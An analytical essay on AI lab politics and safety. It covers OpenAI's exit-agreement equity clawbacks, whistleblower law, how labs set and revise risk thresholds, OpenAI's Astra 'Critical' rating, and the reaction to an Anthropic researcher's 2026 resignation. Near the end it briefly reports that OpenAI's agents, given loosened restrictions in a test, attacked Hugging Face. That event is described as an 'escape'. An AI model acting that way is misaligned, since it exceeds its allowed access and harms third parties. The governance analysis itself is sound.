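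The same problem arises with a bill that Anthropic was quietly promoting in Congress. According to Lansing, who cites Politico, it would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Lansing thinks Anthropic wants to keep regulation in its own hands. Officials would find such a risk hard to demonstrate before release, and in June the government had barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 on much weaker grounds. Anthropic could therefore end up freer than before if Congress made this test the only ground for blocking a model, but the bill would constrain the company if it added to the government's existing powers.

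On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it called for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment but no fine, and the auditor's fee would be trivial for any of the signatories. Companies that had spent the year on opposite sides of the midterms all signed, so signing doesn't show which of them wanted to be restrained.

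### Three ways to read the record

One reading is that labs oppose any law that would bind them. OpenAI's conduct over the EU AI Act and SB 1047 fits this well, as do Google's and Meta's letters and Anthropic's opposition in July 2024. The campaign against Bores also fits, if Brockman's money is a guide to OpenAI's interests. Anthropic's August letter fits poorly.

Another interpretation is that labs support weak rules to forestall strong ones. The accord is the most likely example, because the companies signed it when demands for binding rules were growing and OpenAI had just called for such rules itself. The reduced RAISE Act and OpenAI's request to substitute other standards for SB 53's are also compatible with this interpretation. SB 53 itself is a weaker example, because Newsom had already vetoed the stronger bill. Anthropic also later asked for more than SB 53 required, which would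 be odd if it had backed the bill to prevent stronger rules.

The labs may also differ from one another. OpenAI and Anthropic sent opposite messages about SB 1047 on the same day, although the bill would have imposed much the same rules on both. In 2026 Anthropic paid to support the kind of regulation that OpenAI's president was paying to resist. Anthropic's critics, including people in the White House, could retaliate, and the company later warned its investors of political backlash. Anthropic therefore risked more than the $40 million, which makes the spending a stronger signal than the sum alone suggests.

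Anthropic's position could still be profitable. A rule that requires careful testing costs less for a lab that already tests carefully, so it could raise rivals' costs more than Anthropic's. That would explain its support for SB 53, which made competitors publish plans like the one Anthropic already had. It is a weaker explanation for why Amodei wanted the government to be able to block releases, because the lab with the most dangerous model would lose sales first, and in June 2026 that lab was Anthropic.

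## OpenAI's exit agreements and the price of speaking for researchers

A lawmaker who distrusts a lab's letters could ask people who used to work there. But until May 2024, many former OpenAI employees were bound by a promise never to criticise the company or admit that the promise existed.

Vox revealed the agreement on 17 May. It reported that departing employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024). Equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, as Business Insider notes, so the threat covered much of what these people had already earned.

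### What the documents said

OpenAI's staff held their equity as units in a holding company. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a departing employee who didn't sign a "general release of claims" within 60 days would lose every unit, vested or not. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events. But the agreement let the company decide which releases were acceptable, and the one in OpenAI's exit papers contained much more than such a promise.

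In those papers, OpenAI (2024) asked departing employees not to disparage it to anyone in a way likely to harm its reputation, and set no end date. They could share the terms only with their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back their equity and recover its legal costs. In return, they got only to keep units that had already vested. The holding company's rules allowed 60 days to sign, but this offer expired after seven days.

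The release did allow departing employees to give information to government agencies, but they risked losing their equity if they took a concern to a newspaper.

OpenAI could also make a critic's units almost useless without cancelling them. Holders couldn't sell units on an open market, and the holding company's rules let OpenAI organise the sales and choose who took part. Vox reported that when a departing employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI switched to threatening exclusion from these sales.

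### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 without signing its exit agreement. In an online discussion started by simeon_c, he estimated that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of what his family's net worth would otherwise have been. He wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in future, though he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

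Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that he cared about being able to speak, since few people would give up that much money otherwise. It is much weaker evidence that he had seen some particular danger. OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, which spared him the loss, but he expected to lose the money when he refused.

### OpenAI's response

Altman apologised on 18 May. According to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

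Four days later Vox published the holding company's agreement, which Altman had signed in April 2023. His signature doesn't prove that he knew about this clause, because chief executives sign long contracts without reading every line. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about his knowledge of it and involvement in it. Markov by then worked at Anthropic and was supporting one side of a lawsuit against OpenAI.

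On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees. According to NBC Los Angeles, the company promised not to cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed an exit agreement, and not to enforce the ban on criticism. OpenAI also dropped the ban from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

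The exception was for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the leaver. Senior people were probably the most likely to have negotiated one, and they may also have known the most. Everyone still had to protect confidential information. The memo did not address OpenAI's control over sales of units, but CNBC reported the following month that the company would treat current and former employees alike in these sales.

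### The expected cost of criticism

Suppose a researcher has $2m in vested units and thinks there is a 20% chance of losing them for criticising the company. The expected cost of speaking is then $400,000. OpenAI says it never cancelled any units, so 20% may be far too high. But leavers had to decide based on the risk they believed they faced, and even at 2% the expected cost is $40,000.

The average loss understates the deterrent for someone whose wealth is nearly all in the company. Suppose the $2m is 85% of the researcher's wealth, the same share as in Kokotajlo's case. Losing the units would then leave about $350,000. Economists often assume that halving a person's wealth hurts equally whether they start rich or poor. On that assumption, the researcher would pay about $740,000 to avoid the 20% risk of losing the units.

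The threat also changes what outsiders can learn from silence. Suppose 100 researchers leave a lab, 40 of them seriously worried about its safety, and half of the worried ones would speak out if nothing deterred them. Of the 80 who stay silent, 20 are worried, or 25%. If the exit terms leave only two people willing to speak, 38 of the 98 silent leavers are worried, or 39%. That is close to the 40% among all leavers, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from a leaver's silence. Outsiders who don't know about the terms will still estimate 25%, so keeping the agreement secret made the silence look more reassuring than it was.

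Owning shares is a much weaker deterrent than the threat of having them cancelled. If criticism reduced the company's value by 0.1%, the researcher with $2m in units would lose $2,000. She would lose the same amount if a colleague spoke instead, whereas only the person who speaks risks having units cancelled. Ownership is a stronger deterrent if a disclosure might stop a major release, but it doesn't silence everyone. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) profiled a former OpenAI researcher who publicly called his own $700,000 of equity overvalued. Jacob Coxon avoided both pressures at Anthropic by leaving before any of his equity there vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

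Other pressures don't involve equity. A critic may lose early access to models, a good reference or friends who still work at the lab. Someone in the United States on an employer-sponsored visa may have only 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor. Outsiders can rarely tell how much these worries matter, because nobody has to put them in writing.

Dismissals are easier to see, though people may dispute the reasons for them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says he had written a memo about weak security at the company and had refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign. Zvi cautions in *OpenAI #8* that this is only Aschenbrenner's side. The Information had reported that OpenAI dismissed him for allegedly leaking information.

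### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter entitled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six didn't give their names. Kokotajlo signed it, as did Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and asked them to:

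- stop banning criticism about risk, and stop using vested pay to punish it
- create an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let staff raise concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets
- refrain from punishing people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request was the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee could misjudge a danger or decide too soon that the other channels had failed, and the company couldn't make the information secret again. The signatories answered that people should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily, but that they needed some way to go public until an adequate anonymous process existed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline.

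Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence. But Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the group had made few specific charges, and raised their agreements with OpenAI as a possible reason. That may be right, since the May memo had left confidentiality duties in place. Another explanation is that the signatories had no secret evidence and were judging the race from public information.

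In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to rewards for reporting wrongdoing and seek the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations.

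The exit agreements give the complaint some support. Departing employees who signed kept the right to contact agencies but waived any money from a resulting case. The agreements are less clear on whether employees needed OpenAI's consent to give an agency confidential information. One clause required written permission from the chief operating officer to disclose such information, while another said that nothing in the agreement prevented people from informing an agency. A lawyer might conclude that the second clause prevailed, but a worried employee with seven days to sign might not. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected people's legal right to report, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

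### Whistleblower law in 2026

The letter's signatories complained that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal. California partly addressed this problem with SB 53, a transparency law that took effect in January 2026. The law protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, even if their employer has broken no other rule. It also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

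| Rules | Whom they protect | What people can report | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rules | People who report to the SEC | Possible violations of securities law | Dangers that involve no such violation |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or violations of SB 53, to officials or certain people inside the company | Most other employees, contractors, and statements to the press |
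| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, including contractors | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Dangers that break no rule, and most statements made straight to the press |

SB 53 may not protect an engineer who trains a model but doesn't assess its risks, even if she is the first to notice something alarming. It also doesn't protect disclosures to the press, so a researcher who tells a reporter that her employer's safeguards are likely to fail takes much the same risk as she did before the law, unless another law covers her. Senator Chuck Grassley's federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover more workers and a wider range of dangers, but it also focuses on reports to officials and within companies.

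### Claims of blocked research

People can also say less than they believe because their employer controls what they publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He described people "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products, and complained that its communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over research on risk.

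Miles Brundage gave a milder account when he left OpenAI in October 2024. He wrote that the company's prominence, and the many angles from which it reviewed publications, made it hard for him to publish on everything he considered important. He also thought some limits were reasonable for a company, and had helped write OpenAI's. If lawyers, publicists and policy staff each remove the sentence that troubles them, a review can weaken a paper even when no one means to hide a danger.

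The most specific complaint came from the economist Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI in September 2025. In a parting message to colleagues, Wired reported, he described a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Unnamed sources told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about harms such as job losses, and favoured positive results.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects but was also responsible for building solutions, because it was putting the technology into the world. A spokesperson said the team's work was rigorous and its scope had expanded. Kwon's reply is compatible with Cunningham's complaint, because a company that waits until it has a solution will publish less about problems it can't solve.

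Cunningham's account concerns jobs, so it is only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk. Commercial pressure may work differently for the two subjects, since a forecast of unemployment makes a product unpopular, whereas critics say that talk of extinction makes it glamorous. Still, his account suggests that OpenAI's publications may understate a harm because of what the company chooses to release, even if every published figure is accurate.

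### What the terms reveal about hidden risk

OpenAI's defenders could reply that companies often ask departing employees not to criticise them. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its separation agreements had contained such clauses, and told the people who had signed them that they were free to disclose that they had. OpenAI's terms also did not mention safety, and applied equally to complaints about pay, managers or the quality of ChatGPT.

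This is a good reply to anyone who treats the clause as proof of a cover-up, but a weaker defence of how OpenAI enforced it. One participant in the discussion with Kokotajlo pointed out that employers usually pay extra severance for such a promise. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". A clause can also deter safety warnings even if it wasn't written to do so, especially at a company whose reputation depends partly on safety.

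We can't use the amount departing employees stood to lose to estimate how much OpenAI was hiding. A company that pays someone $2m to keep quiet must think the silence is worth at least that. But OpenAI paid nothing extra, because it was offering people equity units they already owned. We can infer from its terms only that it valued silence more than the trouble it expected the agreement to cause, which may have been very little while the agreement stayed secret.

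The ban probably discouraged criticism of OpenAI's safeguards more than talk of the technology's power. A former employee could predict that superhuman AI might kill everyone without disparaging OpenAI, but saying that the company tested its models carelessly was much more likely to break the agreement. Discouraging such criticism would make OpenAI look more careful than its former staff believed it was.

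Statements people made once they were free to criticise OpenAI are better evidence of what the ban had suppressed, though still incomplete. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on long-term risks, spoke before the release, writing on 17 May that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In the following months others criticised OpenAI's haste, secrecy and broken promises, but they did not reveal a concealed test result showing that catastrophe was near. The confidentiality rules would have made such a result harder to publish than an opinion, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that none existed.

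## Risk assessments written by the labs' own safety teams

The people who know most about a lab's test results are its employees. Safety teams test each model for danger and write much of the system card that the lab publishes with it. The lab sells the models these teams judge, and many team members own shares in the lab.

### How a rating becomes a commercial decision

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on dangerous abilities in its models. It sets thresholds, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. If staff conclude that a model has crossed one, the lab is supposed to add safeguards, delay the release or restrict who can use the model, so a technical judgement can cost the lab a lot of money.

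OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has thresholds for four abilities or situations:

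- The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
- The model can help expert-backed teams to make new weapons of this kind.
- People rely on the model so heavily that it could plausibly sabotage their work in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely.
- The model can automate or dramatically speed up research, including research on AI itself.

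### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy required Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

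In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced that pledge with plans for Anthropic and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argued that if careful labs paused while others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a big lead in developing a highly capable model but can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched their precautions. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival, which is the kind of race many people fear most. Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but it could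 already do that without the policy.

TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it dropped it, but doesn't claim that the growth caused the reversal. Keeping the pledge had certainly become more expensive, but Anthropic's stated reason for dropping it had also become stronger, because it had more capable rivals.

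Dropping the pledge may have made Anthropic more honest in its ratings. Under the old policy, the company would have had to stop its work if staff found a danger they couldn't control, which gave everyone a reason not to find one. Anthropic can now admit that a model is dangerous and carry on, so it has less to gain from understating the risk. The same change makes an alarming rating less useful to the public, since it no longer guarantees a drastic response from Anthropic.

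### Rewriting the thresholds

A lab writes its own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May, saying the new version would better track the threat it was worried about.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significant help | Replaces the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier |
| Who gets the help | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
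| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Two weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In their system card, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. It said this judgement was much less clear than it had been for earlier models. Until May the test had been whether a model could provide "significant help", so Anthropic might have reached a different conclusion under the old wording. We can't be sure, because the old wording also required a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19.

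Anthropic had less to gain from the finding than a critic might suppose, although the timing looks convenient. Its main planned response to crossing the threshold was to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. Fable 5 already blocked most questions about biology and chemistry, so a different finding might not have cost Anthropic many more sales.

The threshold for automated AI research has changed more often. In February, a model would cross it by compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. By July, the threshold would be crossed if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress was doubling in speed, plausibly because of automation.

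Anthropic illustrates a doubling of the pace of progress with a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, which multiplies effective computing power by nine. Fitting two such years of progress into one would multiply it by 81.

Anthropic also decided in July that only the overall speed of progress counts toward the threshold. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut progress from a ninefold gain a year to a threefold one, but help from AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the speed, since two successive threefold gains make a ninefold one, but the threshold isn't crossed because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might continue in such a case, and that the threshold should capture the start of runaway acceleration. This distinction is sensible, but it lets a lab depend on AI for much of its progress without crossing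 the threshold.

### Time and evidence

The Decoder noted in 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews a great deal since GPT-4. OpenAI was also turning to automated tests that could keep up with more frequent model updates. Automation can get more testing done in less time, so a shorter review isn't necessarily worse.

Still, rushed testing tends to lower the risk rating. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability once, but a week of failed attempts is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The less time testers have, the more likely they are to miss an ability that a determined user would find.

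Weak testing methods have the same effect. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. A company set on hiding problems probably would not have disclosed them.

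By 2026, evidence that could settle whether a model had crossed a risk threshold was hard to find. When Anthropic concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, it admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it also surveyed its own staff.

Researchers who use a model every day may know more about what it still can't do than any standard test can show. But they also know which answer would bring extra safeguards, and they may own shares or want their colleagues' launch to go ahead. Pride could instead lead them to overstate the model's abilities, because a model that can do a researcher's job is an achievement. A small survey can't separate these influences from honest judgement.

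In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process for such decisions was "breaking down". Anthropic partly made up for the uncertainty by publishing a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which its policy would have required only if the model had crossed the threshold.

### Who makes the final decision

Safety teams don't make the final decisions at OpenAI or Anthropic. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder. Anthropic publishes a broader assessment, called a Risk Report, every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, approve each report. The board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being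 dangerous too.

Anthropic bars outside reviewers of these reports from having a financial interest in the company, but the chief executive who approves the reports has one. The reports also weigh risks against benefits, and the first, from February 2026, has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company. A company that counts its own success as a safety benefit will find it easier to justify almost any launch, though Anthropic may be right that the world is safer with a careful lab at the frontier.

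The safety team's own interests are more mixed and could push a risk rating up or down. Finding a danger can bring the team staff, computing power and influence, while a team that never finds anything may look unnecessary. But a team that keeps raising false alarms will annoy its colleagues and may fail to persuade them when a danger is real.

### Anthropic's ratings in 2026

Anthropic's system cards, including those for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, rate the risk in words.

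| Model | Month | Rating | What Anthropic added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | May | Catastrophic risks "remain low" | The model was no more capable than Mythos Preview |
| Fable 5 | June | Misalignment risk "low" | General release created new ways for harm to arise |
| Sonnet 5 | June | Misalignment risk "very low" | The risk was higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Opus 5 | July | Misalignment risk "very low" | The model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold |
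| Opus 5.5 | September | Misalignment risk "low" | The same |

Misalignment risk is the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. Anthropic attaches no probabilities to the terms "very low" and "low", so the move from the first in July to the second in September may not reflect an increase in risk. Anthropic also uses the terms inconsistently. The summary of Fable 5's system card called the risk "low", while the Opus 5 card later reported the same assessment as "very low".

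Anthropic based its risk rating of Opus 5 partly on the model being less capable overall than Fable 5 and showing no new worrying tendencies. Comparing models this way saves work, but small increases in risk can build up unnoticed when each model only has to resemble the last. If risk rose by 20% with every release, it would be about six times as high after ten releases. Anthropic does rate the risk higher than for models released before Mythos Preview, according to a passage quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 5*.

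### OpenAI's rival clause and its "High" ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework under which it might adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

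The conditions don't allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards to the level of a reckless rival's. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and "more protective" could mean only slightly more protective. If every lab adopted a similar clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their safeguards.

OpenAI has also rated models higher than its evidence required. On 23 January 2026, Altman announced that OpenAI would soon reach the High level for cybersecurity. According to CISO Marketplace (2026), he announced "exciting launches" for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, at the same time. The following month, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution.

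How much caution a High rating shows depends on what it costs the lab. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has crossed a threshold, and that releasing such a model without safeguards would cost it $400m in lawsuits and lost trust. A low rating then has an expected cost of $80m. If the safeguards are ready, a High rating might cost only $20m in annoyed customers, making it the cheaper choice. If building the safeguards would delay the launch and cost $200m, the low rating is cheaper.

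A lab motivated only by profit would rate the same model differently depending on whether its safeguards were ready. A precautionary High rating from a lab with safeguards ready is therefore weak evidence of how worried the lab is, and a low rating deserves more suspicion than usual if the safeguards aren't ready.

### Astra's "Critical" rating

A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity "extremely high". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached that threshold.

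On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later. The *Safety overview* (2026) opened by calling Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and reported the Critical rating in the next sentence.

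The Astra rating is a strong example for anyone who suspects that labs use danger as advertising, but it also had drawbacks for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Astra finding as one of two reasons for strengthening its safeguards throughout training. The other was its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. A company that wanted only publicity would not risk interrupting its customers' work.

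Astra launched only 27 days after the first warning, so the rating didn't keep it off the market for long. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so outsiders couldn't be sure what the next model rated Critical would trigger. Internal tests can still stop a launch, though, and OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after testing its behaviour.

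### What METR found at Anthropic

Outsiders usually see only what a lab publishes, but METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026. It also interviewed employees and read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR accepts no payment for its work, although labs give it free use of their models.

According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned some of the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI explained much of the increase. But METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration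 that was occurring".

Few other findings support the deflation claim as directly, because METR could compare what Anthropic published with what Anthropic knew. But Anthropic understated its speed just before a share sale, when investors would probably have found that speed impressive. If it had wanted to use danger to sell shares, it would have had little reason to do this.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had withheld details of what was driving the speedup because they were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster (post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. If he is right, a commercial interest in secrecy can make a risk report too mild even when nobody wants to reassure the public.

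In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), citing Gizmodo, reports that Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing of 2 November that the threshold might be near, and treated it as reached in the version of 10 November. Anthropic's policy allows it to treat the threshold as reached when it expects progress to double in speed, so the finding didn't require a sudden breakthrough.

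Trading in Anthropic's shares began nine days later. The finding may have impressed some buyers, but Anthropic had other reasons to disclose it. METR had published five days earlier, and investors could have sued if the filing had left out something important.

Crossing the threshold also means that Anthropic must now, under its own policy, get an outside review of any Risk Report on such a model if it has heavily redacted the public version. Its promises to delay could also apply. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November.

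### Low-risk models, dangerous technology

Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly covers every future model from every lab, while a system card assesses one model with its current safeguards. His company, Anthropic, can therefore rate its own models as low risk without contradicting him.

Suppose today's best models carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the risk doubles with each generation. Counting today's models as the first generation, the eighth would carry a 12.8% chance, and the chance of a catastrophe from at least one of the eight would be about 23%. Someone who believed these estimates could honestly call today's models very low risk and the technology extremely dangerous.

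Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. On that view, a low risk rating for a carefully built model doesn't rule out grave danger from a carelessly built one, even one from the same lab.

A weakness of this defence is that a lab can always say the dangerous model is the next one. If Amodei is right about the technology, Anthropic's risk ratings should rise well before a catastrophic model arrives. They have risen a little since Mythos Preview, but they don't include probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they are rising fast enough.

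A risk rating for one model also leaves out that model's effect on later ones. Opus 5 may be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe itself, but its sales help pay for its successors, and its work on AI research helps Anthropic build them sooner.

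## The Anthropic resignation of September 2026 and the charge of marketing before a share sale

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rated several dangers from its models as low. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed with him. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and many people suspected that the warnings were advertising.

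### What the researchers wrote

Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain, had spent about three years training new models, mostly at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his thread, quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that improves itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but believed they must build it first because nobody else would act responsibly. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt".

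Less than 90 minutes later, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces his post, which said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligence do what people intend. Hubinger's figure covers the decade to 2036, so it is not an estimate for Coxon's earlier date.

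Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems that may become smarter than people, then posted a statement in a personal capacity, which Revkin (2026) reproduces in full in *Are We Cooked?*. Marks wrote that developers carry on partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they think they are racing against less responsible rivals. He also wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

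Some people doubted that Coxon knew enough to say this. The political analyst Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon had reached so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job" (reprinted in Osterhout, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, 2026). Coxon told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for four months, and Marcus points out that he had spent more than two years at OpenAI before that. From his time at the two labs, Coxon knew well what researchers there feared, but he had much less authority on whether AI will kill everyone.

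### What Coxon gave up

Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, so he left with none. He kept his equity in OpenAI.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars, but gives no exact figure. The amount also depends on what we compare his resignation with. Suppose Anthropic had granted him $4m of shares over four years, with the first $500,000 vesting after six months. He would have collected that $500,000 by working two more months. To collect the other $3.5m, he would have had to stay for another three and a half years, which he can now spend earning money elsewhere. The $500,000 is therefore the better measure of what he lost by resigning in September rather than November.

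Coxon's first shares would have vested in about the second week of November, shortly before trading began on the 19th. Someone who wanted to frighten investors into paying more for his own shares would have waited for them to vest before resigning. Coxon's loss of the shares is therefore good evidence that he was not trying to profit from Anthropic's share price, but it is not evidence of what Anthropic wanted.

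His OpenAI equity is a possible motive if fear raises the value of AI companies in general. But he had just told millions of people that OpenAI was behaving irresponsibly, which seems unlikely to support its share price. He probably didn't risk losing that equity by speaking, since OpenAI had dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers in 2024.

### The charge from left and right

*Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (Internazionale, 2026) summarises a Jacobin essay in which Richard Seymour calls such warnings a sales pitch. He argues that they also justify the race, because a company can present careless rivals as a reason to build faster. Seymour doesn't accept that language models have aims of their own. In his account of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had connected its models to tools and loosened their restrictions for a test, and the programs did what people had set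 them up to do. He argues that describing this as an escape made them seem more formidable.

The left was divided on this. A day after Seymour's essay appeared in Jacobin, the magazine published a reply by Leigh Phillips, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which objected to dismissing real dangers as hype and whistleblowers as "tech bros".

The right-wing Daily Wire presented the alarm as hysteria that benefits only a few people, and described Coxon's "pitch" as a call for government regulation and slower innovation. Marcus also found an apparently right-wing thread that portrayed Coxon, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative.

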